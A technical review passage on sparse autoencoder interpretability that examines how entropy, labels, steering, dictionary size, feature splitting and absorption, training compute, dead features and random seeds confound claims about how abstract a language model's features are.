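Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used entropy to compare trained Pythia models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random copies, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Entropy therefore reflects something that comes from training.

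High entropy doesn't always indicate abstraction, however. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Features in this control had consistently high entropy, even though the input no longer identified any word. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) computed entropy over every position where a feature fires, both for features that reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder and for features that don't. Each group had a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. The reproducible features ranged from single words to higher-level concepts with many wordings, while the others ranged from punctuation to fragments of words. A feature can therefore fire on many different tokens because it tracks an idea or because it tracks a few letters.

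Entropy can also miss feature splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes and mainly helps the model predict the "s" that follows. They also show separate apostrophe features for contractions such as "we'll" and "won't". These features all fire on nearly the same token and have entropy close to zero, as would one general apostrophe feature in a smaller dictionary.

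### Labels and ratings

A person can also judge abstraction from a feature's label, since "sarcasm" sounds more abstract than "words beginning with W". But the label usually describes a small part of what the feature does. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure in which they measured each feature's activity on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and kept the 20 on which it was most active. They gave GPT-4 five of these, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on five more of the strongest fragments and five random ones. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

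Weak activations can be much more common than strong ones, and the label may not fit them. Judging by the ratings in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, text that strongly activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is closely related to the bridge, but the median text that activates it is unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found significantly lower scores when they used only random fragments. Part of that drop occurs because a few random fragments rarely include one that strongly activates the feature, so the drop alone doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

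*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gives more direct evidence from a manual check of 60 cases in which a Gemma 3 27B feature fired on a sentence in English and Russian but missed it in one of the Serbian scripts. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of the cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. One person made all the judgments. The sample contains only misses, so labels may fit ordinary cases better.

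The generality of a label also depends on which model writes it. For one feature, Claude Sonnet wrote "mice" and Google's Gemini Flash Lite wrote "animals in studies". Someone rating abstraction would score these labels differently, though the feature is the same. The choice of model also affects how many features are sorted as having labels that describe meaning rather than surface form. At layer 53, the study's classifier put 55% of Claude's labels and 70% of Gemini's in the meaning category, for nearly the same set of features.

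Interpretability scores measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity, so they don't measure abstraction either. A simple rule about letters can predict activity well. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, the feature for the letter W scores 0.55 and the feature for legal terms scores 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on 20 million activations from Pythia-70M. Average interpretability scores were similar throughout, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the activations have dimensions. This favors the method, because a larger dictionary explains more of the activations with features that are just as easy to interpret. But if larger dictionaries contain narrower features, a score that stays level as the dictionary grows doesn't measure how general the features are.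 The test used a very small model, so it doesn't show that scores stay level at every scale.

Higher interpretability scores in larger models may not mean that those models have learned better concepts. Heap and colleagues scored features by giving a language model an explanation of each one and asking it to pick out the tokens on which the feature fires. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, and they rose with model size in both. A random model has learned nothing, so better concepts can't explain the rise in its scores. Heap and colleagues gave every dictionary 64 times as many features as the model's activation dimension, so the dictionaries grew from about 33,000 features for the smallest Pythia model to 262,000 for the largest. They speculate that features become more specific, and so easier to recognize, as the autoencoder grows.

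### Place in a hierarchy

Some researchers compare two features to see which is more general, rather than placing each on an absolute scale. One test is whether feature A fires wherever feature B does, and elsewhere too. A feature for tourist attractions should pass this test against a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In a larger dictionary, though, training may stop the tourist-attraction feature from firing on the bridge, because the narrower feature already covers that case. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the general feature fail the test even though the model hasn't changed.

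Lindsey and colleagues instead traced connections between features, starting from a Haiku feature for harmful requests in general. Many of the features that feed into it respond to specific dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, and fire in ordinary text as well as in conversations with the model. The general feature fires mostly when a user asks for something harmful. This clear hierarchy describes how the features affect one another as well as when they fire.

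Finding the most abstract features depends on the text used to train the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. They connect this with the hypothesis that the model learns separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning joins them into a general category. A simpler explanation is that the dictionaries' training data contained few refusals, so refusal features would have done little to improve reconstruction. In that case, changing the dictionary's training text could make an abstract feature appear or disappear.

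A hierarchy also shows only where features sit relative to each other. A larger dictionary can split features into narrower ones, which adds levels below a feature without making it more general. Comparing the number of levels in two models' dictionaries is therefore a poor way to tell which model has more abstract features.

### Whether steering works in new contexts

The most direct evidence that a model uses an abstract feature comes from changing the feature's activity and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Haiku feature that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in the middle of a journal citation, and switched on the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 instead. The model's prediction for the year of publication changed from 1995 to 1998, so the features do arithmetic in citations as well as in plain sums. In another experiment, they switched on features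 for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of a poem's first line. Across 25 randomly sampled poems, Haiku ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Researchers could compare success rates like this between models.

Testing for influence is stricter than measuring overlap. Of the 27 multilingual features in the antonym experiment, 20 (74%) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (37%) had enough influence to remain in the simplified circuit for all three. An overlap ratio also counts a feature as fully shared even if it affects some languages more than others. For example, the features that push the model to say "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents.

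Splitting by language would probably distort steering less than it distorts overlap. If a shared feature splits into English and French versions that point in nearly the same direction, steering with the English version may still work on a French prompt, even though it never fires there on its own. But the experimenter also has to choose the steering strength. In the antonym experiment, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, a level they call unnatural. A strong enough push may produce the expected word even if the feature plays little part in the model's ordinary processing. Comparing two models by steering would require a random sample of features from each and a common rule for setting the strength, since six times normal activity can be a much larger change in one model than in another.

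## What a larger dictionary adds: rarer concepts and split features

Training a larger dictionary on the same model adds features for some concepts that were too rare to have their own in a smaller dictionary, and splits some general features into several narrower ones. The same model can therefore appear to have more abstract concepts because of the added features, or fewer because of the splitting.

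### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues measured the first effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person decided whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists barely counted if it said "especially" Feynman, and didn't count if it only gave him as an example.

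The researchers looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, so that they could count how often each name occurs in text like the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

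$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{F_{\text{alive}}}$$

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Alive features | Even chance at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that comes up once in 8 million tokens probably has no feature in the first two dictionaries but probably has one in the third. The nominal sizes would be misleading here, because the largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

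Even the largest dictionary is far from complete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but among the dictionary's 34 million features, the researchers found ones for only about 60% of the boroughs. They conclude that the model has many more features than they found.

Most of the concepts a larger dictionary adds this way are probably specific. The concept of a bridge comes up at least as often as any particular bridge, so it should pass the threshold first. But abstract concepts can also be rare. Most web pages, for example, never touch on unreliable narration. If researchers trained a dictionary of 1 million features on a small model and one of 34 million on a large model, they might find a feature for unreliable narration only in the large model, even if both models represent the idea equally well. They could then wrongly report that the concept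 emerged with model size.

The rule comes from one layer of one model, and from concepts such as "cadmium" or "turnip" whose occurrences can be counted by searching for a name, which isn't possible for a concept like sarcasm. It is also unclear whether the autoencoders' training data or the model's matters, because the two were very similar for Sonnet. A missing feature could mean that the concept was rare in the autoencoders' training text or that the model learned it less distinctly. Templeton and colleagues point out this ambiguity, which matters when comparing models because only the second explanation is about the model.

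A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it with a combination of more general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a smaller dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. A larger dictionary might use a single feature for the city.

### Splitting, and features that carry new information

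Feature splitting also appears in the same three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues report that the single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each covering something more specific. In the largest dictionary, the neighbors of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include separate features for Alcatraz and the Presidio.

A larger dictionary can also add a new concept in the same small region of the model's activations where it splits an existing one. In this neighborhood, the two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features, but the smallest has nothing similar.

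It can be hard to tell whether a larger dictionary has added rarer concepts or split existing features. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. To see what the larger size added, they started from a layer 15 feature that fires on historical events harmful to humanity. They gathered its closest neighbors by direction, six from each of two 32,000-feature dictionaries trained in different ways and 24 from a 128,000-feature dictionary. GPT-4o's descriptions of all 36 features shared a theme of wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events.

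One feature in the larger dictionary fires only on Brexit, while the most similar feature in the smaller dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. He et al. take this as a sign that wider dictionaries can learn entirely new features. But it could also be splitting, since Brexit is arguably a historical movement and the general feature may have covered it before. The example comes from a single cluster, so it doesn't show how often either happens. Both sizes used the same target of 50 active features per token, so the average feature in the larger dictionary had to fire on fewer tokens, whether or not its features were new.

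A better test, called SAE stitching, moves features from one dictionary to another. Adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one should improve the reconstruction if the feature carries information that the smaller one lacks. Researchers call these novel features. If the smaller dictionary already has the information, adding the feature should usually make the reconstruction worse, because the same component is then included twice. These are called reconstruction features.

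Two dictionaries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, show both kinds of added feature. One has 768 features and the other has 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) have no close match in the smaller one, meaning no feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). One of these unmatched features fires on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary lowers its squared error by almost 10%. Adding the other 879 tends to raise the error. They are more useful as replacements for the features they resemble, because the swap lowers L0 with a fairly small increase in error. For example, the 768-feature dictionary has a single feature for weekdays, while a dictionary with 49,152 features has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on.

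The 0.7 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and these dictionaries are far smaller than those for Claude, so the proportions may be quite different in Claude's. Still, if large parts of a bigger dictionary are new information and finer divisions of old information, then "more abstract features" can mean either, and one can increase without the other.

Whether a larger dictionary appears more abstract can depend on whether researchers count its abstract features or measure their share of the total. In an invented example, one dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 200 (20%) are abstract, and a larger dictionary for the same model has 2,000. The larger dictionary has 800 novel features, 200 of them abstract. In addition, 50 of the old abstract features split into 250 narrow ones, and the other 950 old features stay the same. The larger dictionary therefore has 350 abstract features, 75% more than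 the smaller one, but they make up only 17.5% of its total.

### Absorption

When a feature splits cleanly, the new features together cover everything the original did. In absorption, the general feature stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. This is harder to notice because the feature's strongest examples still fit the label.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task with a known answer. They gave the model a couple of solved examples, followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from the model's activations on the word. When a feature fails to fire, they can use the probe to check independently whether the activations contain the letter information.

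In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 3, one feature appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed words and no false alarms. It does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe for words starting with S classifies it correctly. A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first feature's similarity. Because it fires about five times as strongly, it still contributes a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction.

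Chanin and colleagues then set features to zero one at a time to see which ones the model's answer depended on. For "short", the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature before zeroing it. For this word, the "short" feature carried the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature would normally carry.

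The sparsity penalty explains why training would produce such a result. As with the invented Golden Gate Bridge feature, one feature along a combined direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. If "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and equally strong, merging them cuts the penalty on this token by about 29%. The reconstruction is still perfect, because "short" always starts with S, so its direction never has to be represented without the other one.

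Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder with four features. When the known features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside a second, more common one, the autoencoder's feature for the common one stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present. The dictionary had room for all four features, so its size didn't cause the failure.

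In real models, the researchers found some absorption in every autoencoder they tested. These included hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The published rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a case only when the general feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated. They also couldn't apply the measure past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

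Ordinary splitting also occurred. In one layer-0 dictionary, one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This does little harm because the two features are easy to recognize and combine. Splitting was also more common at lower L0, so a researcher who changes sparsity along with dictionary size can't attribute the extra splitting to size alone.

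Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because the right answer is known. First letters are not very abstract, but the argument about the penalty applies wherever a specific concept always comes with a general one, so absorption could also affect translation overlap. Suppose a model has a general concept of bridges, and the dictionary also has room for a feature that fires on the French word "pont". That feature may absorb the general one on French text. The bridge feature would then fire on the English paragraph but not on its French translation, which would lower the overlap.

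### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

If small dictionaries omit concepts and large ones divide or absorb them, there may be no size at which a dictionary is simply a list of the model's concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The novel features found by stitching show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's feature directions to show that the features of larger dictionaries aren't basic units. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work with this method, in which a meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into components for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

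On this view, researchers can't say how many abstract features a model has without specifying a dictionary size. Comparisons between models could still be meaningful, but researchers would need to repeat them at several dictionary sizes to see whether the ranking holds.

Another response is to change the training so that general features remain as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Matryoshka design for this purpose, and Google DeepMind adopted it for Gemma Scope 2. The smallest nested portion of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations alone, so it can't use a "short" feature that belongs to a larger portion. If its "starts with S" feature didn't activate on "short", the small portion's reconstruction would get worse, and training would penalize that.

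Matryoshka training should therefore make abstraction scores less sensitive to the total number of features. Researchers still influence the scores by choosing the sizes of the nested portions, and absorption can still happen between two features in the same portion. Comparing a Matryoshka dictionary for one model with an ordinary dictionary for another would add the training method to the existing differences between them.

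### The argument that general features come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that models have a definite set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more and more of them while keeping the general ones. Splitting would then be a temporary problem in dictionaries that are medium-sized or have too few active features.

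Their starting assumption is that a model's representation of an input *x* is a sum of *M* directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

The total number of features, *M*, can be enormous, but any one input contains at most *K* of them. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. They prove that if inputs combine the atomic features in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with a lower maximum number of active features. Any dictionary with fewer than *M* features would need at least 2*K* active features on some inputs.

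They illustrate this with a tree beside a sidewalk. Someone who sees the two together every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the first part. The plain words "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe the same things with shorter descriptions. So a compact vocabulary tends to consist of basic concepts, even when some of them often occur together.

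Real dictionaries are much smaller than *M*, so the more useful result is the one they call the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that atom *i* is present in an input, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the *m* most common ones. A dictionary of size *m* that is close to the best possible, with the right sparsity, recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

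where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and the condition admits rarer atoms. The dictionary therefore recovers a growing list of atoms in order of frequency, and anything on the list at one size stays there at every larger size.

This fits the finding that larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker than what Templeton and colleagues observed. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of *m*, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles that number. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and are proportional to 1/*i*, which Templeton and colleagues suggest may explain their threshold, *T*(*m*) stays so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly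 as large as *M*. The weak guarantee isn't evidence that recovery fails, since Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than guaranteed in simulations, and they say that the bound could probably be improved.

The theorem doesn't cover hierarchies, because it assumes that any atom sometimes occurs without any other, and a "dog" never occurs without a "pet". Peng and colleagues prove a second version for families with one parent and two children. In a large enough dictionary, some feature fires when the parent is present, and others fire for each child. To describe what happens as the dictionary grows, they imagine it having one, two or three features available for the family. With one, it learns a general pet feature. With two, it does better to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately, and the general feature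 returns.

### The tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and classification. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 features, on embeddings of 90 million texts.

Most features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted in the larger ones. For Gemini, 72.6% had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every one of the five larger dictionaries, and for Nemotron, 69.4% did. Matching features by the texts on which they fire gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

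Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

The third test is the most relevant to abstraction. It measured how well the best single feature tracked each category in three hierarchies with known answers (word prefixes, geography and species). On average, tracking was best at one of the two largest sizes for every level of every hierarchy. The letter "a" in the Gemini dictionaries shows the predicted dip. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix that activate the general "a" feature.

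| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" have taken over most of those cases from the general feature. At 131,072, the general feature again covers nearly all of them, alongside separate features for all four prefixes. Results that stopped at 2,048 features would have suggested that larger dictionaries eliminate general features.

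But the dictionaries in the table also differed in L0, the number of active features per input. It was 32 for the two smaller dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may be mainly a result of allowing too few active features. What looks like an effect of dictionary size in these experiments could therefore mostly be an effect of L0.

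Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. The 131,072-feature Gemini dictionary contains 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Even if the number of broad features stays constant, the average feature becomes narrower as the dictionary grows, so an abstraction score may not stay level. The theory is encouraging for someone looking for a particular general feature, but a study that reports a dictionary's average generality would still have to compare dictionaries of the same size.

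### Whether this carries over to generative models

Peng and colleagues call testing other representations, such as residual streams, a natural next step, so their evidence doesn't yet cover the kind of activation that most SAE studies use. A residual-stream vector has to carry the meaning of the text and also whatever later layers need to predict the next token. It may contain many more atoms than an embedding, and a dictionary that is large for embeddings might be medium-sized for a generative model.

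The theory offers an explanation for the Claude 3 Sonnet results. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong for dictionaries of that size. The features for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other San Francisco landmarks would then each include the same San Francisco component, which would explain why they point in similar directions. With a weaker penalty, the shared component should separate into a general San Francisco feature, but only Anthropic can test this on Sonnet. In the Gemini dictionaries, the typical cosine similarity between features for different two-letter prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 features to 0.008 at 131,072, although the number of active features also doubled.

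The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues used nearly the same task, identifying first letters, and found more absorption with 65,000 features than with 16,000. The larger dictionary's expansion factor is 28, not far from the 32 and 43 of the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models. Raising L0 reduced absorption in Gemma, but the first-letter features then fired on many wrong words. These features were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing dictionary size or sparsity is not enough to solve absorption.

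The disagreement comes partly from an assumption about how strongly features fire. Let *z*₁ be the strength of a parent feature with direction *a*₁, and *z*₂ the strength of its child with direction *a*₂. The same sum can be written in another way:

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 - z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, every feature that is present has strength 1, so *z*₁ − *z*₂ is zero whenever the child is present, and the parent feature doesn't activate. The right-hand side is the absorbed solution. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be present more strongly than its parent. In that case *z*₁ − *z*₂ would sometimes be negative, and because an autoencoder's feature activations can't be negative, this solution isn't available. Whether general features return in larger dictionaries for generative models may depend on which assumption fits those models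 better, which neither paper measures.

The two training objectives also differ. Switching off a feature always reduces a sparsity penalty, but Peng and colleagues instead fixed the number of active features, so there is no benefit to switching one off when more are available than the autoencoder needs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries with a fixed number of active features. Two papers on different kinds of model aren't enough to settle the question, but for generative models the direct evidence currently favors absorption.

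Peng and colleagues also speculate that different models share one set of atoms and that larger models learn more of it. If they are right, a larger model would have additional concepts, most of them rare, and researchers would need a larger dictionary to find them. Evidence for a shared set is modest so far. The Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, with 131,072 features each, shared about 11,000 features (8%) at a correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5.

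### A comparison between Gemma and Llama

Published comparisons between models often use whatever dictionaries are available. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they calculated from the weights alone which tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on a few of them. A feature that promotes "frozen", "freezing" and "freezer" would probably qualify. Because a feature tied to one family of words scores well, this measure is nearly the opposite of a translation test for abstraction.

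In both Gemma models, the share of semantic features was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. In Llama, it rose from close to zero in the early layers to more than 50% in the last. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to architecture. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B has a separate matrix for each.

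The dictionaries may have differed in size as well. Liu and Deng show Gemma 2 9B features numbered as high as 16,382, which suggests a dictionary of 16,384, and the smallest Llama Scope dictionaries have 32,768 features. If Liu and Deng used Llama Scope, their Llama dictionary had at least twice as many features as their Gemma dictionary, with an expansion factor of at least 8 compared with 4.6. Splitting could then have given Llama more features tied to single words.

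The difference in dictionary size between Llama and Gemma probably didn't produce the main result. Liu and Deng also checked which input tokens each feature responds to, and by that measure Llama's share was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third. Both curves come from the same features, so dictionary size can't easily explain why one rises while the other falls, but the architectural explanation accounts for both.

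Dictionary size is a bigger problem for comparing the models' overall shares of semantic features. On average across layers, 24.0% of features were semantic in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama. The similar Gemma figures are weak evidence that model size makes no difference, because Liu and Deng set the cutoffs separately for each model, at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through it. If every feature in one model became narrower, because of the model or its dictionary, the cutoffs would move too and much of the change would disappear from the averages.

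## Training compute, dead features and random seeds

Each token of SAE training takes more compute on a larger language model, so the larger model's dictionary can easily get less training. An undertrained dictionary has fewer working features, and those are less reliable. Either problem can be mistaken for a property of the language model.

### The cost of one training token

In a dense SAE, meaning one that computes with every weight on every token, the encoder multiplies a vector of *d* numbers by a matrix of *F* × *d* weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so this step costs 2*dF* operations, and the decoder costs the same. Training then works backward through the network to find how each weight affects the loss, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total per token is

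$$\underbrace{2dF + 2dF}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{8dF}_{\text{backward}} = 12dF$$

With 16,384 features, this comes to about 2.0 × 10⁸ operations for a model with *d* = 1,024 and 1.0 × 10⁹ for one with *d* = 5,120. If researchers spend the same compute on both SAEs, the wider model's SAE trains on a fifth as many tokens.

Some SAEs take less compute to train. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active features on each token, and wrote code that skips most of the work for the others. Most of the remaining compute goes to the encoder's forward pass, so the total is closer to 2*dF* per token. That is still proportional to *d*, so the wider model's SAE trains on about a fifth as many tokens.

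Researchers also have to run the language model to get its activations, which takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. Running Gemma 2 27B up to its middle layer takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, around 30 times as many as training a dense 16,384-feature SAE on those activations. Researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations, but the extra computation is another reason to use shorter SAE training runs for large models.

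### Spending a budget on features or on tokens

For a given model, training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so at a fixed budget, more features mean fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both for dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet to find the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws. The number of features grew somewhat faster, although they warn that this may change at higher budgets. They used the analysis to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-feature dictionary.

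If the number of features grows faster than the number of training steps, each feature gets less training as the compute budget increases. Suppose, using invented exponents, that the best number of features grows as compute to the power 0.6 and steps as compute to the power 0.4. With 100 times the compute, the dictionary would have about 16 times as many features but only 6.3 times as many steps, or 40% as many steps per feature. A compute-optimal large dictionary can therefore have features that are less fully trained than those of a compute-optimal small one.

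Gao and colleagues call this way of choosing a budget "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because researchers want the features, not the reconstruction. A larger dictionary can more easily reach a lower loss without having better features. They also trained dictionaries until the loss stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as *F*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *F*^0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary 16 times as large would therefore need five to six times as many tokens.

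Public SAEs don't necessarily follow this rule. The 1-million-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on four times as many tokens as the smallest one, whereas the rule would give 12 to 15 times as many. This doesn't prove that the largest dictionary is undertrained, because the smallest may have converged well before its training ended, and Gemma Scope uses a different type of SAE.

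### Dead features

The share of dead features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries rose from about 2% in the smallest to 65% in the largest. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce these rates, and the results from GPT-4 support this. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in a 2-million-feature dictionary for GPT-2 when they took no steps to prevent it. To reduce this share, they initialized each feature's encoder direction to match its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4.

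That dictionary has more alive features than the 34-million-feature dictionary for Sonnet (about 15 million compared with about 12 million), even though its nominal size is smaller.

Dead features can also distort a comparison between dictionaries of the same nominal size. Suppose a small model and a large model each have a dictionary of 65,536 features, with 5% dead for the small model and 50% dead for the large one. That leaves about 62,000 working features for the small model and 33,000 for the large one. Smaller dictionaries tend to have broader features, so the large model could look more abstract only because half of its dictionary is dead.

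Even the count of alive features is approximate. Both research groups call a feature dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens. A working feature that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has about a 43% chance of being counted as dead. Some of the "dead" features in the largest dictionaries may just be very rare.

### Why rare features suffer first

A feature normally learns only from tokens on which it is active. In 500 million training tokens, a feature that should fire on 1 token in 10,000 has about 50,000 examples, and one that should fire on 1 in 10 million has about 50. Cutting training to 100 million tokens reduces these to 10,000 and 10. The common feature will probably be almost unaffected, while the rare one may never form. This limit is in addition to the frequency threshold for larger dictionaries, since a dictionary can be large enough to include a rare concept but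 not be trained long enough to learn it.

An undertrained dictionary tends to miss rare concepts, and most of these are specific, so it should contain too many broad features relative to narrow ones. If the larger model's dictionary had less training, its features would be broader on average and the model would look more abstract. But undertraining would lower other scores, such as translation overlap, if the missing features respond to rare ideas in several languages.

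### The same training with a different seed

Two dictionaries can also differ when their training data and settings are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

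They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

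Many, but not all, of the unshared features are harder to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary fires on characters inside longer words. When a study finds an interesting feature in a large model but not in a small one, the difference may therefore come from the random seeds.

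More training increased the overlap between the features learned from different seeds, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. For a 131,072-feature dictionary on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to share a higher fraction of features, but they kept the expansion factor about the same, so the larger model also had a larger dictionary.

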